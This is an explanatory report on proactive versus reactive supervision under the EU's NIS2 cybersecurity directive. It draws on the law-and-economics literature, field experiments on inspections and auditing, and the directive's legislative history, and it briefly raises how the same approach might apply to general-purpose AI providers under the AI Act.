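# Proactive and reactive supervision under the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity law, and its use as a model for general-purpose AI

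## What NIS2 requires and what it means to supervise before or after a breach

NIS2, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), is a European Union law on the cybersecurity of organisations that many people depend on, such as power companies, hospitals, water suppliers, telecoms operators and food producers. It replaced a 2016 law on the security of network and information systems (hence "NIS"). NIS2 sorts organisations into essential entities and important entities, which have the same security duties but are supervised differently. Public authorities may inspect an essential entity at any time, without suspecting a breach of the rules, but they act against an important entity only once something suggests that it is breaking them.

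Sector and size mostly determine whether an entity is classed as essential or important. For example, a large electricity company is essential and a medium-sized maker of frozen food is important. Important entities can also be large. Vehicle manufacturing is on the law's second list of sectors, so even a very large carmaker normally counts as important unless a government designates it as essential.

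The European Parliament and Council split supervision this way to limit its administrative burden. In the law's preamble, they wrote of a fair balance between that burden and duties that match the risk. An authority that had to visit every frozen-food factory on a schedule would need many more inspectors, and every factory would need staff to prepare for the visits.

### National laws and national supervisors

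NIS2 is a directive. According to the European Union's *Types of legislation*, a directive sets a goal that member states must reach through their own laws, while a regulation applies in full across the Union. A Finnish hospital therefore answers to the Finnish law that puts NIS2 into effect. Member states had until 17 October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law, a step called transposition. Article 5 also lets them keep or adopt stricter rules, provided these fit with the rest of EU law. Each country therefore has its own version of the rule of "same duties, different supervision". ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, warns in *Supervision of entities in scope* that the details of supervision depend on national legislation.

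Article 8 requires each member state to designate at least one competent authority to carry out supervision and to give it adequate resources, but the article does not define what counts as adequate. In Luxembourg, the regulator ILR supervises a range of sectors.

Member states must also have computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs), which help organisations detect attacks and recover from them. A CSIRT may be part of a competent authority, but its role is to give technical help, while the authority checks whether organisations have obeyed the law.

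### The two duties

Article 21 requires both essential and important entities to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage the risks to the computer systems they use. In its FAQ, *Directive on measures for a high common level of cybersecurity*, the European Commission lists ten elements that every company must address, including plans for handling incidents, backups, checks on suppliers, staff training, encryption, access controls, and procedures for assessing whether the measures work. An organisation's management body must approve and oversee the measures, and its members must take training so that they can judge them. An organisation that finds that it falls short must correct the problem without undue delay, whether or not it has been inspected.

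The article requires a level of security that suits the risk, taking into account the organisation's size, its exposure, the likelihood and severity of incidents, the state of the art and the cost. It sets no fixed standard, though the Commission must adopt more exact technical requirements for some digital businesses, such as cloud providers. The same duty can therefore require very different measures from a national grid operator and a regional waste company. This flexibility also makes compliance hard to judge from a distance, because someone has to look at the risks and the measures together.

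Article 23 requires organisations to report significant incidents. The directive defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or of the services that a system offers. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others.

Suppose a hospital discovers at nine on Monday morning that ransomware, a program that locks files until the victim pays, has shut down its booking system. By nine on Tuesday it must send an early warning indicating, where applicable, whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. By nine on Thursday it must send a fuller notification with a first assessment of the incident's severity and impact. A final report on the likely cause and the remedies is due within a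 month of that notification. If the incident is still going on by then, the hospital sends a progress report instead, and the final report is due within a month after it has dealt with the incident.

These reports go to the CSIRT or, in some countries, to the competent authority. Under Article 23, notifying must not in itself increase an organisation's liability. Without such protection, a careless organisation would have a strong reason not to report.

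The reporting channel may change. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which would amend NIS2, refers to a parallel plan for a single entry point, run by ENISA, through which organisations would file incident reports. On 21 October 2026 the national governments agreed their position on simpler cyber reporting rules, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). This agreement is a step in the legislative process and does not by itself change anyone's duties.

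### Ex ante and ex post supervision

In ex ante (proactive) supervision, an authority may carry out checks without any sign of a breach, while in ex post (reactive) supervision it does so only after such a sign. "Breach" here means a failure to meet the law's duties, such as having no backup plan or reporting an attack a week late. In cybersecurity, the word can also mean a break-in to a computer system.

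Drink-driving checks illustrate the difference between ex ante and ex post supervision. In countries that allow random breath tests, police can supervise ex ante by stopping every tenth car and testing the driver, even if nobody has driven badly. An officer who pulls over a car only when it weaves between lanes is supervising ex post. The alcohol limit and the offence are the same in both cases, but random tests are more likely to catch a drunk driver who is driving straight.

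Essential entities are subject to both proactive and reactive supervision, and important entities only to reactive supervision. Article 32, on essential entities, gives authorities powers such as random checks and regular audits, and does not require them to suspect non-compliance first. The label "ex ante" comes from the preamble and does not appear in the article. Under Article 33, authorities act when they have "evidence, indication or information" that an important entity allegedly does not comply. *NIS 2 Essential and Important Entities*, from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, sets the two lists of powers side by side and shows that many are the same, so an important entity under suspicion can expect much the same inspection as an essential one.

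Essential entities do not necessarily get regular visits. Article 31 allows member states to let their authorities prioritise by risk, and the preamble suggests sorting essential entities into risk categories, each with its own type and frequency of inspection. Article 32 refers to "regular" audits without giving an interval. An essential entity that its authority considers low-risk might wait years for an inspector. But it cannot rule out an inspection, and much of the value of ex ante supervision presumably comes from that.

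Articles 21 and 23 bind essential and important entities equally, but essential entities have to do more to prove compliance, and have to do it earlier. According to the preamble, important entities should not have to document their compliance systematically, and authorities should have no general obligation to supervise them. ILR therefore requires essential entities to submit regular deliverables, such as a risk analysis and a description of their security measures, but exempts important entities from doing so. Once a trigger exists, however, Article 33 allows the authority to ask an important entity for its documented cybersecurity policies, and a company that had written nothing down because of the exemption would have none to provide.

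### A sign of a breach need not be an incident

Under Article 33, an authority may act "ex post" when it has information that suggests a breach of Article 21, even if no attack has occurred. For example, it may act if a former employee of a food company reports that the company has no plan for restoring its systems after an attack.

Conversely, attackers may breach a careful company by exploiting a flaw that nobody knew about. The company must report the incident if it is significant, but it may well have met Article 21 in full, since the article requires measures that suit the risk and does not require that they always succeed.

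Under NIS2, a trigger can come from other authorities, other organisations, citizens, the media, publicly available information or the supervisory authority's other work. That authority judges whether the material suggests a potential infringement. On paper, the threshold is low, and a credible newspaper story could meet it.

Article 33 allows broader supervision than some official guidance suggests. In its table of supervision mechanisms, ILR lists incident notifications under ex post supervision, together with information that companies provide after an incident and on request. That may be how most important entities will first come into contact with their supervisor.

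Under Article 11, CSIRTs may scan the publicly accessible systems of both essential and important entities without any prior suspicion, as long as the scans are non-intrusive and do not disturb the services. The scans are meant to help entities rather than supervise them, by finding badly configured systems and warning their owners. Article 11 leaves open whether a scan could lead to a formal inquiry, but this seems possible in some countries, because a CSIRT can be part of a competent authority and a trigger for supervision can emerge from an authority's other activities.

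A low threshold for acting is of little use if the authority never receives any sign of a problem. Outsiders can often spot an out-of-date web server, but they can't see that a company's backups don't work or that its board approved a risk analysis without reading it. Reactive supervision can catch these internal failures only if an insider reports them or an incident exposes them after the damage is done.

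### Inspection is not prior approval

"Ex ante" causes a second misunderstanding, because in other areas of law it often refers to permission. For example, a drug company needs authorisation before it may sell a new medicine. In the drink-driving example, the equivalent is the driving licence, which a person must hold before driving. The random breath test applies to people who are already driving.

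Under NIS2, ex ante supervision means that an authority can check an entity before there is any sign of a breach, though the entity may already have been operating for decades. Articles 31 to 33 do not require a power company to obtain the authority's consent to its security measures before it supplies electricity. Article 20 does require approval of those measures, but from the company's own management body. Member states must also keep a list of the entities in scope, which have to provide their names, contact details, sectors and the internet addresses of their systems. The list identifies the entities under supervision but does not give the authority a veto over who may operate.

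Prior approval delays every applicant, including the careful ones, and the official who grants it judges a plan at a single moment. An inspector delays nobody's launch and sees what an organisation does in practice, possibly several times over the years, but may arrive after a bad start has already caused harm. An objection to licensing therefore doesn't automatically apply to ex ante supervision in the NIS2 sense, which doesn't include a power to stop dangerous activities from starting.

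### The same question for AI models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also divides general-purpose AI models into two classes. These models can perform many different tasks, and companies can build them into many products. The upper class consists of models that the Act treats as posing systemic risk because of their capabilities or reach. The AI Act is a regulation, so it needs no transposition, and a single body, the AI Office within the European Commission, supervises the companies that provide the models. Providers of general-purpose models have duties such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The AI Act mainly varies the duties between classes, whereas NIS2 keeps the duties equal and varies the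 supervision. The NIS2 method could be added to the AI Act's classes, but it is an open question whether the AI Office should inspect providers of systemic-risk models routinely and providers of other general-purpose models only on suspicion.

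## Theory and field experiments on inspecting before or after harm, 1984 to 2018

Decades before NIS2, economists asked whether governments should set safety rules for dangerous activities in advance or let victims sue after an accident. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published in a law journal in 1984), the economist Steven Shavell identified four factors that affect the choice: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

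Economists also use the terms "ex ante" and "ex post", but they mean before and after an accident. Under NIS2 the terms mean before and after the first sign that a company has broken the rules, so an authority that acts ex post is still enforcing rules, unlike a court awarding damages. But reactive supervision has the same weakness as lawsuits, since it depends on someone noticing that something has gone wrong and tracing it to the right company.

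### Safety rules and lawsuits

The threat of a lawsuit gives a firm a financial reason to take a precaution only if the precaution costs less than the damages the firm expects it to save. Suppose a water company could spend €100,000 a year on tested backups, which would cut the yearly chance of a long outage from 10% to 5%. An outage would cost its customers €5 million, so the backups would save them €250,000 a year on average and are worth buying. If customers always sued and won, the company would bear the full cost of outages and would buy the backups. If only three outages in ten led to a successful claim, the backups would save the company €75,000 a year in damages, and it would not buy them.

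In a companion paper with a formal model, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, wrote the firm's problem as choosing its spending on care, x, to make this total as small as possible:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, q is the chance of a lawsuit if harm occurs, h is the harm and y is what the firm owns. A court cannot collect more than the firm has, so the most it can lose is min(h, y), the smaller of the two. The socially best level of care minimises x + p(x) × h. The firm therefore has too little incentive to take care whenever a lawsuit is uncertain or the harm exceeds its assets. If the water company owned only €1 million, the backups would be worth at most €50,000 a year to it, even if a lawsuit were certain.

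Courts can partly correct for a low chance of a lawsuit by raising damages. A later survey, *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008), gave the rule that if liability follows harm with probability q, damages should equal the harm divided by q. The water company with a three-in-ten chance of a claim would then owe nearly €17 million for a €5 million outage. The remedy fails if the company does not have €17 million, so a low chance of a lawsuit weakens incentives most when firms are also small.

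Firms often know more than regulators about the risks they pose. In Shavell's model, the regulator cannot see how much harm each firm might do, so it sets one standard based on the average. Low-risk firms then take too much care and high-risk firms too little, whereas under liability each firm would adjust its care to its own risk. Shavell also considered a regulator that knows something about the risk that firms don't. In that case, firms that underestimate the danger take too little care. Cybersecurity probably has both problems. A hospital knows which of its machines would stop surgery if they failed, while an authority that sees incident reports from many hospitals may know sooner which kind of attack is spreading.

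Lawsuits tend to have lower administrative costs than regulation because they cost money only when harm occurs, while a regulator has to pay its inspectors even when there is none. Each lawsuit is expensive, though. Shavell's survey cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that reaches a victim.

He concluded that governments had made broadly sensible choices in leaving ordinary accidents to the courts and regulating serious health and environmental hazards directly. Many of the harms that NIS2 addresses resemble pollution more than ordinary accidents. A person whose medical records turn up for sale may never learn which company lost them, and a power cut can spread small losses over a million households, few of which would find it worth suing.

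### Why governments use both

Most countries use both regulation before harm and liability after it. For example, they license medicines and also let patients sue the manufacturer. Shavell's model gives one reason to combine them. If firms also face liability, the regulator can set a lower standard than it would otherwise need. This spares low-risk firms some expense, while the fear of lawsuits pushes the riskiest firms to exceed the standard. Liability adds nothing where lawsuits are very unlikely or firms have very few assets, because no firm then does more than the standard requires.

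Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, identified uncertainty about the law as another reason. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if a court decides that it took too little care, but the firm has to choose its level of care before it knows how much the court will require. Extra care then reduces both the chance of an accident and the chance of being found negligent.

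Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in an earlier version of the paper, showed that the effect depends on how uncertain a firm is about the level of care a court will require. If the firm has a fairly good idea of that level, a little more care is enough to meet it safely, so the firm tends to take more care than is worthwhile. If it has almost no idea, a little more care barely changes its odds in court, so it takes too little. Their example of great uncertainty was genetic engineering, which was then new. A minimum safety standard helps in such cases, but it should be set below the ideal level of care because liability will push firms beyond it. Where firms are already overcautious, a minimum standard makes things worse.

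Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment of the same title, called the result a conjecture and completed the argument by adding an assumption they described as mild. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* uses a different argument to reach a similar conclusion for accidents that kill or seriously injure people, where no payment can fully compensate the victim.

The "appropriate and proportionate" measures required by Article 21 are about as hard to predict as a negligence standard. A food company cannot be sure in advance what its authority will accept, and if it is unsure enough, the reasoning of Kolstad and colleagues suggests that it will do too little. An inspector who visits before any harm occurs can tell the company roughly what the authority expects. Essential entities are more likely to get that help. Guidance could provide some of it to everyone else, though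 it would not be based on an inspection of each company's systems.

### The chance of detection

The usual economic model of deterrence has a simple condition. A firm complies when the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds what it saves by not complying:

d × F > G

In this condition, d is the chance that the authority finds the breach in a given year, F is the penalty, and G is the yearly saving, net of the firm's own losses. A firm that skips backups saves their cost but bears some of the damage from an attack, and for many firms that is reason enough to comply without a supervisor.

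An authority can find a breach in two ways. A signal, such as a complaint or an incident report, reaches it with probability s, or it finds the breach in a random inspection, which happens with probability r. The breach escapes only if both fail. The chance of no signal is 1 − s and the chance of no inspection is 1 − r. If the two are independent, the chance that both fail is (1 − s)(1 − r), so the chance of detection is:

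d = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − r)

For an important entity under NIS2, r is zero and the formula reduces to d = s. Everything then depends on the signal.

Suppose a company saves €200,000 a year by neglecting its backups and would pay €2 million if its authority found out. It complies only if the chance of detection exceeds 10%. The table compares a breach that outsiders rarely notice with ones that are easier to spot.

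| Chance of a signal in a year | Chance of detection without random inspections | Expected penalty | Chance of detection with a 10% inspection rate | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | €40,000 | 11.8% | €236,000 |
| 10% | 10% | €200,000 | 19% | €380,000 |
| 50% | 50% | €1,000,000 | 55% | €1,100,000 |

If there is only a 2% chance of a signal and there are no random inspections, neglect is very profitable. The authority could deter it with a penalty of more than €10 million, but a medium-sized company may not have that much, which is Shavell's problem of limited assets. It could instead inspect at random a little more than 8% of the time, or about once every twelve years. The same inspections add little when a breach already has an even chance of coming to light, so random inspection is most useful against breaches that leave no outward trace.

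Inspections also find problems in time to fix them. If a breach has a 2% chance of producing a signal each year, the chance of detecting it within five years is just under 10%. Adding a 10% yearly chance of inspection raises this to about 47%.

The formula overstates how much inspectors detect, because it assumes that they find every breach when they visit. If they notice the neglected backups only half the time, a 10% inspection rate has the same effect as a 5% rate. The chance of detection falls to 6.9% and the expected penalty to €138,000, so the company goes back to neglecting its backups. Improving the quality of inspections can therefore matter as much as increasing their number.

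It also treats s as fixed, but careless companies can lower it. A company that does not monitor its network may fail to notice an intruder and so have no incident to report. Reactive supervision is weakest for such companies, which presumably need supervision more than most.

### Starting with persuasion

Many firms break rules because they have misunderstood them or put off a dull job, and the deterrence condition barely applies to those firms. In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that a regulator should start with persuasion and escalate only if the firm does not cooperate. They drew the options as a pyramid. Advice and persuasion are at the base, where most cases should end. Warnings are above them, then fines, and the power to put a firm out of business is at the top. The regulator moves back down the pyramid if the firm starts to cooperate.

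The argument rests partly on the fact that a regulator cannot know a firm's motives in advance. A heavy fine for an honest mistake wastes money and causes resentment, while endless patience with a cynical firm encourages it to keep breaking the rules. A regulator that starts gently can learn from the firm's response which kind it is dealing with. On this view, persuasion works better when both sides know that the regulator can and will use harsher measures.

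If the first violation discovered leads only to a warning, a calculating firm has no reason to comply until the warning arrives. At the 11.8% annual chance of detection in the table, that takes about eight and a half years on average, and at 2% it takes fifty. Persuasion as a first step therefore needs fairly frequent contact between regulators and firms. Reactive supervision provides little of it, and an important entity that first hears from its authority about a suspected breach may well respond through its lawyers.

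### What a routine visit achieves

The effect of inspections is hard to measure because inspectors often go where there is already trouble. Levine (2012), testifying to a US House committee about his own study of inspections, said that about half of the roughly 100,000 workplace safety inspections US authorities carried out each year followed complaints or accidents. These workplaces have more injuries than others to begin with, which makes inspections look useless or even harmful. Injury rates also tend to fall after a sudden spike whether or not an inspector comes, which makes inspections look more effective than they are.

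From 1996 to 2006, California's safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, picked some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 that were eligible but not picked. Each comparison workplace was in the same industry and region as its counterpart and had a similar number of employees. The study used injury data from workers' compensation claims rather than firms' own logs, because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, which can make injuries seem to rise.

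Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others (95% confidence interval about 2% to 18%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (about 8% to 51%). Both intervals are wide but exclude zero. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period studied. Levine and colleagues found no evidence of lost jobs or sales. Slightly fewer of the inspected firms had closed by 2006 (4.4%, against 5.6% of the others), but that difference could easily be chance.

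This is good evidence for routine supervision. These workplaces had done nothing to attract an inspector apart from belonging to a dangerous industry, and the visits still prevented injuries. Levine suggested that firms might have fixed a violation, learned something from the inspector or become more aware of safety. Learning and awareness can help even a firm that doesn't fear a fine.

The study has two gaps that matter for NIS2. It did not measure how the threat of a visit affected workplaces that were never inspected, which is the effect the deterrence formula describes, so the full benefit of random inspections could be larger than 9.4%. It also left out inspections that followed complaints or accidents, so it shows that routine visits do some good, but not that they are a better use of inspectors' time than responding to complaints.

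### Random or targeted visits

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat came closer to that comparison. The state pollution regulator had too few inspectors to visit every plant as often as the rules required, and it used its own judgement about where to send them. According to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary from the research centre J-PAL, researchers working with the regulator took a sample of 960 highly polluting plants, randomly assigned 481 to extra inspections and left the other 479 as they were. Each of the 481 was to have at least one visit in the first quarter of the year and a two-in-three chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year.

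Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that the number of inspections more than doubled but compliance rose only slightly. The random visits turned up fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose, which it concentrated heavily on the plants it expected to be worst. Half of all plants got fewer than one visit a year, while the dirtiest might get ten.

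Duflo and colleagues then built a model of the regulator's choices, fitted it to the experiment and simulated other ways of using the same number of inspections. In the simulations, inspections targeted by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as random ones. They also found that the regulator had poor information about the plants' pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

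The penalties help explain why the extra visits achieved so little. In a separate study of Gujarat's pollution auditors, Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so a plant slightly above it had little to lose from another visit. In terms of the deterrence condition, the experiment raised r for many plants whose F was close to zero.

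Gujarat's regulator could visit a plant without evidence of a breach, so its targeting was a form of risk-based ex ante supervision. The result therefore doesn't support NIS2's treatment of important entities. The closest equivalent under NIS2 is the freedom that Article 31 gives authorities to prioritise among essential entities. The Gujarat and California results are compatible, because Cal/OSHA drew its random sample from industries that it already considered dangerous. Together, the two studies suggest that an authority should use what it knows to decide where most of its inspectors go, and keep some random visits among high-risk organisations to find problems it doesn't know about.

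### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Authorities that rely on private auditors need fewer inspectors, but auditors have a conflict of interest when the companies they audit choose and pay them. Gujarat had required yearly audits of certain polluting plants since 1996. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The rules limited audit firms to three years in a row with the same plant, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

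These safeguards did not work well. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than it would have cost to take all the required measurements. Some auditors had evidently not taken them. Independent engineers repeated the measurements and found that 29% of the audits had wrongly reported readings as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would look plausible.

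The researchers ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants, about half of which moved to a new system. They randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the new system and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers rechecked a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned more.

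Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the change did not come simply from hiring more honest people. The plants' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary). The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, presumably because they now expected the regulator to learn the truth.

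Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package and could not measure each one's effect separately. They had reasons to think the changes depended on one another. Higher pay alone, for example, would not stop a plant from bribing its auditor if nobody rechecked the results. An authority that copied only the random assignment, or only the rechecks, might get much less than the full effect.

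The finding also matters for security audits by outside firms, for which NIS2 usually makes the audited organisation pay. An auditor who hopes that a client will hire it again has a reason to be lenient, whether it is measuring effluent or reviewing access controls. An audit paid for by the audited organisation can still be reliable if someone else picks the auditor, sets the fee and checks the work.

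### From injuries and pollution to security

The auditor experiment probably applies to cybersecurity better than the other two studies do, because security auditors can have the same conflict of interest. The remedy may be harder to copy. A second engineer can measure the same chimney ten days later with the same equipment, and a large difference between the readings suggests an error, but two competent security auditors can honestly disagree about whether a network's protections suit the risk. Rechecks would work better for questions with a definite answer, such as whether the company can restore its booking system from a backup.

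The 9.4% fall in injuries carries over to cybersecurity much less well. A missing machine guard poses the same danger until someone fits one, but attackers look for another way in when a company closes one. Fixing a tenth of a company's weaknesses might therefore prevent far fewer than a tenth of its incidents, or far more if the fixes include the weakness that most attackers use. The broader result, that an unprompted visit can lead firms to correct faults, seems more likely to hold, because organisations could fix plenty of security faults quickly once someone pointed them out.

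The threefold advantage of targeted over random visits in Gujarat depends on what the authority knows. The state's regulator had poor information, yet its targeting still beat random choice, which is encouraging for a new cybersecurity authority that has little more than a register of companies. But smoke and effluent are easier to notice from outside than an untested backup, and random visits are one of the few ways to find out how common such hidden faults are.

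The random checks that Article 32 allows for essential entities could also produce better evidence. An authority could choose some of the organisations it inspects at random, as Cal/OSHA did, and compare them with similar ones it did not inspect. Serious cyber incidents are too rare and too dependent on luck to be a good measure in a small country. The authority would do better to test a few specific things in both groups a year later, such as whether backups can be restored and whether former employees can still log in.

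## How the line between essential and important entities was drawn, 2014 to 2022

NIS2 sets different supervision rules for two groups of companies, an idea taken from earlier EU laws. It keeps much of the older wording but changes the rule that decides which group a company belongs to, because the previous rule had produced very different results across countries.

### Two forerunners

The eIDAS Regulation of 2014 covers electronic identification and "trust services", such as issuing the digital certificates behind electronic signatures. A provider of these services can apply for "qualified" status, which gives its products more legal weight. A qualified electronic signature, for example, has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. Under Article 19 of the 2014 text, all trust service providers had to manage their security risks and report serious incidents. Under Article 17, national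 supervisors checked qualified providers both ex ante and ex post, but acted against the others only ex post, when informed that a provider allegedly did not meet the requirements.

Unlike essential entities under NIS2, qualified providers chose to join the upper class, presumably because the status helped them sell their services, and they needed their supervisor's approval before they could offer a qualified service. Another difference was that they had extra duties and had to pay for an independent audit at least every two years.

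The first NIS Directive, adopted in 2016, applied a similar division to a much wider group. Governments had to identify "operators of essential services" in seven sectors, including energy, transport, health and drinking water. It also covered online marketplaces, search engines and cloud companies, which it called digital service providers. Under Article 15, authorities could assess whether operators complied and demand evidence such as audit results, without first suspecting a breach. Under Article 17, they acted against digital service providers only when they had evidence of a failure. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2020), which accompanied the proposal for NIS2, attributes this "light-touch" approach to the nature of the providers' services and operations. The providers did not have to collect proof that they followed their security policies, and authorities had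 no general obligation to supervise them. NIS2 later treated important entities in much the same way.

| Law | Open to checks without a trigger | Ex post supervision only | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| eIDAS (2014) | Qualified trust service providers | Other trust service providers | Information that a provider "allegedly" falls short |
| First NIS Directive (2016) | Operators of essential services | Digital service providers | "Evidence" that a provider falls short |
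| NIS2 (2022) | Essential entities | Important entities | "Evidence, indication or information" that an entity "allegedly" falls short |

The 2016 trigger, which required evidence, was the narrowest. An authority might have doubted whether an anonymous tip amounted to evidence, but under NIS2 the tip could count as an indication. The 2016 directive also set security duties differently for operators and digital service providers. Governments wrote the rules for operators, while EU rules fixed those for digital service providers and governments could not add to them. NIS2 dropped this difference in duties but kept the difference in supervision.

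### What went wrong with the first directive

The European Commission reviewed the 2016 directive in 2019 and 2020. Its staff visited all 27 member states, 12 of them by video because of the pandemic, and interviewed 117 national authorities, 136 operators and 18 digital service providers.

Governments differed widely in which operators they identified. Finland accounted for 10,897 of the 15,676 operators. One country had listed every healthcare provider, down to doctors' practices, while five countries had listed at most one operator in the health sector. Some governments treated a waterworks as essential if it served more than 10,000 people, and others only if it served more than 500,000. A major railway company in one large member state had to follow the rules, while one in another did not.

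Security rules and reporting varied almost as much. Some governments wrote only general principles, while others even set a minimum password length. In the 2019 reporting round, one country received 266 incident reports from operators and six received one or none. The European Commission concluded that these numbers did not reflect how many incidents had occurred. Most governments had set the reporting threshold so high that few incidents met it.

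Proactive supervision was limited in practice. Many authorities made little use of their powers over operators, and systematic compliance checks were even rarer. In countries that gave detailed figures, only about 15% to 20% of an authority's staff typically worked on supervision. In a survey for the review, 63% of the 46 authorities that responded thought they had too few staff. The sample was small and 17% of it was Danish bodies, but the result fits what the Commission heard on its visits.

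Reactive supervision did even worse. Most authorities did not know the names of the digital service providers they were responsible for, so most providers never heard from them. A large majority faced no compliance checks. The providers also reported almost no significant incidents, so the authorities lacked the signals that reactive supervision needs. This is evidence against the approach, which NIS2 also uses for important entities, but the results can't be attributed to reactive supervision alone. There was no reliable register of providers, and the rules on which country was responsible for a cross-border provider were unclear. Proactive authorities would also have been unable to inspect companies they didn't know about. The lists of entities that NIS2 requires should solve that problem, but they won't make hidden failures easier to detect.

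Penalties were weak everywhere. Where governments set fixed amounts, the maximum ranged from about €1,400 to €5 million, with a median of around €100,000. The European Commission knew of no penalties that had been imposed, although it knew of cases in which the directive would have allowed one. The company in the earlier example, which saved €200,000 a year by neglecting its backups, would still have saved money if it had paid a €100,000 fine every year. The first directive is therefore poor evidence of what either kind of supervision can achieve when breaches are penalised.

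### Why the Commission kept two levels

The Commission considered a smaller reform in which governments would still have identified the operators, but at least some digital service providers would have come under the same supervision as operators. It preferred a new directive that would replace identification with a general size rule and keep reactive supervision for the less critical sectors.

The Commission proposed moving cloud providers from reactive supervision to the stricter essential category because banks, hospitals and power companies had come to depend on their services. Its proposal kept online marketplaces and search engines under reactive supervision and added social networks, food companies, waste firms and many manufacturers to that group.

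The argument for two levels of supervision was mostly about workload. The European Commission estimated that the new directive would cover about 110,000 medium-sized and large entities, roughly 67,000 of them essential and 43,000 important. Authorities could concentrate on essential entities, and important ones would avoid the cost of constantly documenting their compliance. The Commission expected authorities to need 20% to 30% more resources, compared with 30% to 40% under a more modest reform.

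These estimates also show that the division could achieve little by itself. The number of supervised organisations would rise about sevenfold, and far more steeply outside Finland. An authority whose resources grew by 25% would then have less than a fifth as much as before to spend on each organisation. Even if it ignored the important entities, it would have less than a third as much for each essential one. Ending the identification process would free some staff, and the Commission warned that its counts were mostly too high, but few essential entities could have expected frequent visits.

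The Commission did not weigh the risk that important entities, exempt from the paperwork, would have no records to show when an authority investigated them. According to statistics in its assessment, only a third of EU enterprises with at least ten employees had written documents on their computer security, and fewer than half of enterprises kept log files to analyse after an incident. Larger companies probably do better.

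The Commission also did not estimate the cost of leaving all 110,000 organisations open to checks at any time and letting authorities choose among them by risk. It estimated that the new directive would reduce the cost of incidents by €11.3 billion over ten years, compared with €8.3 billion for the more modest reform. The calculation started from a 2015 estimate of what cybercrime costs a typical company and a count of about 450 incidents in 2019. It covered the whole package, so it can't show how much of the benefit, if any, comes from having two levels of supervision. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal reviewer, gave the assessment a "positive with reservations" verdict in *Impact assessment / Revision of the Network and Information Security Directive*.

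### The negotiations of 2021 and 2022

The Commission's proposal of December 2020 generally classified medium-sized and large companies by sector alone. Those in the more critical sectors would be essential entities, and those in the other listed sectors would be important entities.

The proposal then went to the European Parliament and to the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws. In June 2021 the Czech government asked for a clearer account of how ex post supervision would work, especially what would trigger it. Its request appears in a collection of national comments from the Council of the European Union (2021). By September the country chairing the talks had drafted an answer. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise proposal on the scope of the NIS 2 Directive* (2021) lists possible triggers, from citizens' tips to media reports, and suggests that authorities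 sort essential entities into risk categories. The list of triggers later went into the preamble of NIS2.

The presidency also changed how the two classes were divided, merging the two lists of sectors into one and making size the main test. Large companies would be essential and medium-sized ones important. Governments could still classify a medium-sized company as essential if, for example, it was the country's only provider of a vital service.

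The draft kept the two levels of supervision, with the aim of "a fair balance of obligations for both entities and competent authorities". The phrase gives no way to determine where the balance lies, so it could equally have justified a much larger or much smaller class of essential entities.

Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement in May 2022. The Council of the European Union (2022) then promised to approve the law if Parliament adopted the agreed text, and Parliament did so that November. The final version has two lists of sectors, as the Commission wanted, but it separates large companies from medium-sized ones within the first list, as the presidency wanted. An ordinary company is essential only if it is large and in one of the more critical sectors. The essential class is therefore narrower than in either draft, at least until governments add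 to it, and the estimate of 67,000 essential entities is probably too high for the law as adopted.

### The final rules

Articles 2 and 3 set the rules for sorting organisations, starting with their sector. Annex I lists the sectors of high criticality: energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, IT services for businesses, public administration and space. Annex II lists other critical sectors: post, waste, chemicals, food, some manufacturing, research, and digital providers such as marketplaces and social networks. The law does not normally cover organisations whose activities appear in neither annex.

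Size comes next. NIS2 borrows the EU's general definition of small and medium-sized enterprises, which dates from 2003:

- A company is large if it has at least 250 staff, or if its yearly turnover exceeds €50 million and its balance sheet total exceeds €43 million.
- A company below that level is medium-sized if it has at least 50 staff, or if its turnover and its balance sheet total both exceed €10 million.
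- Anything smaller is usually outside the law.

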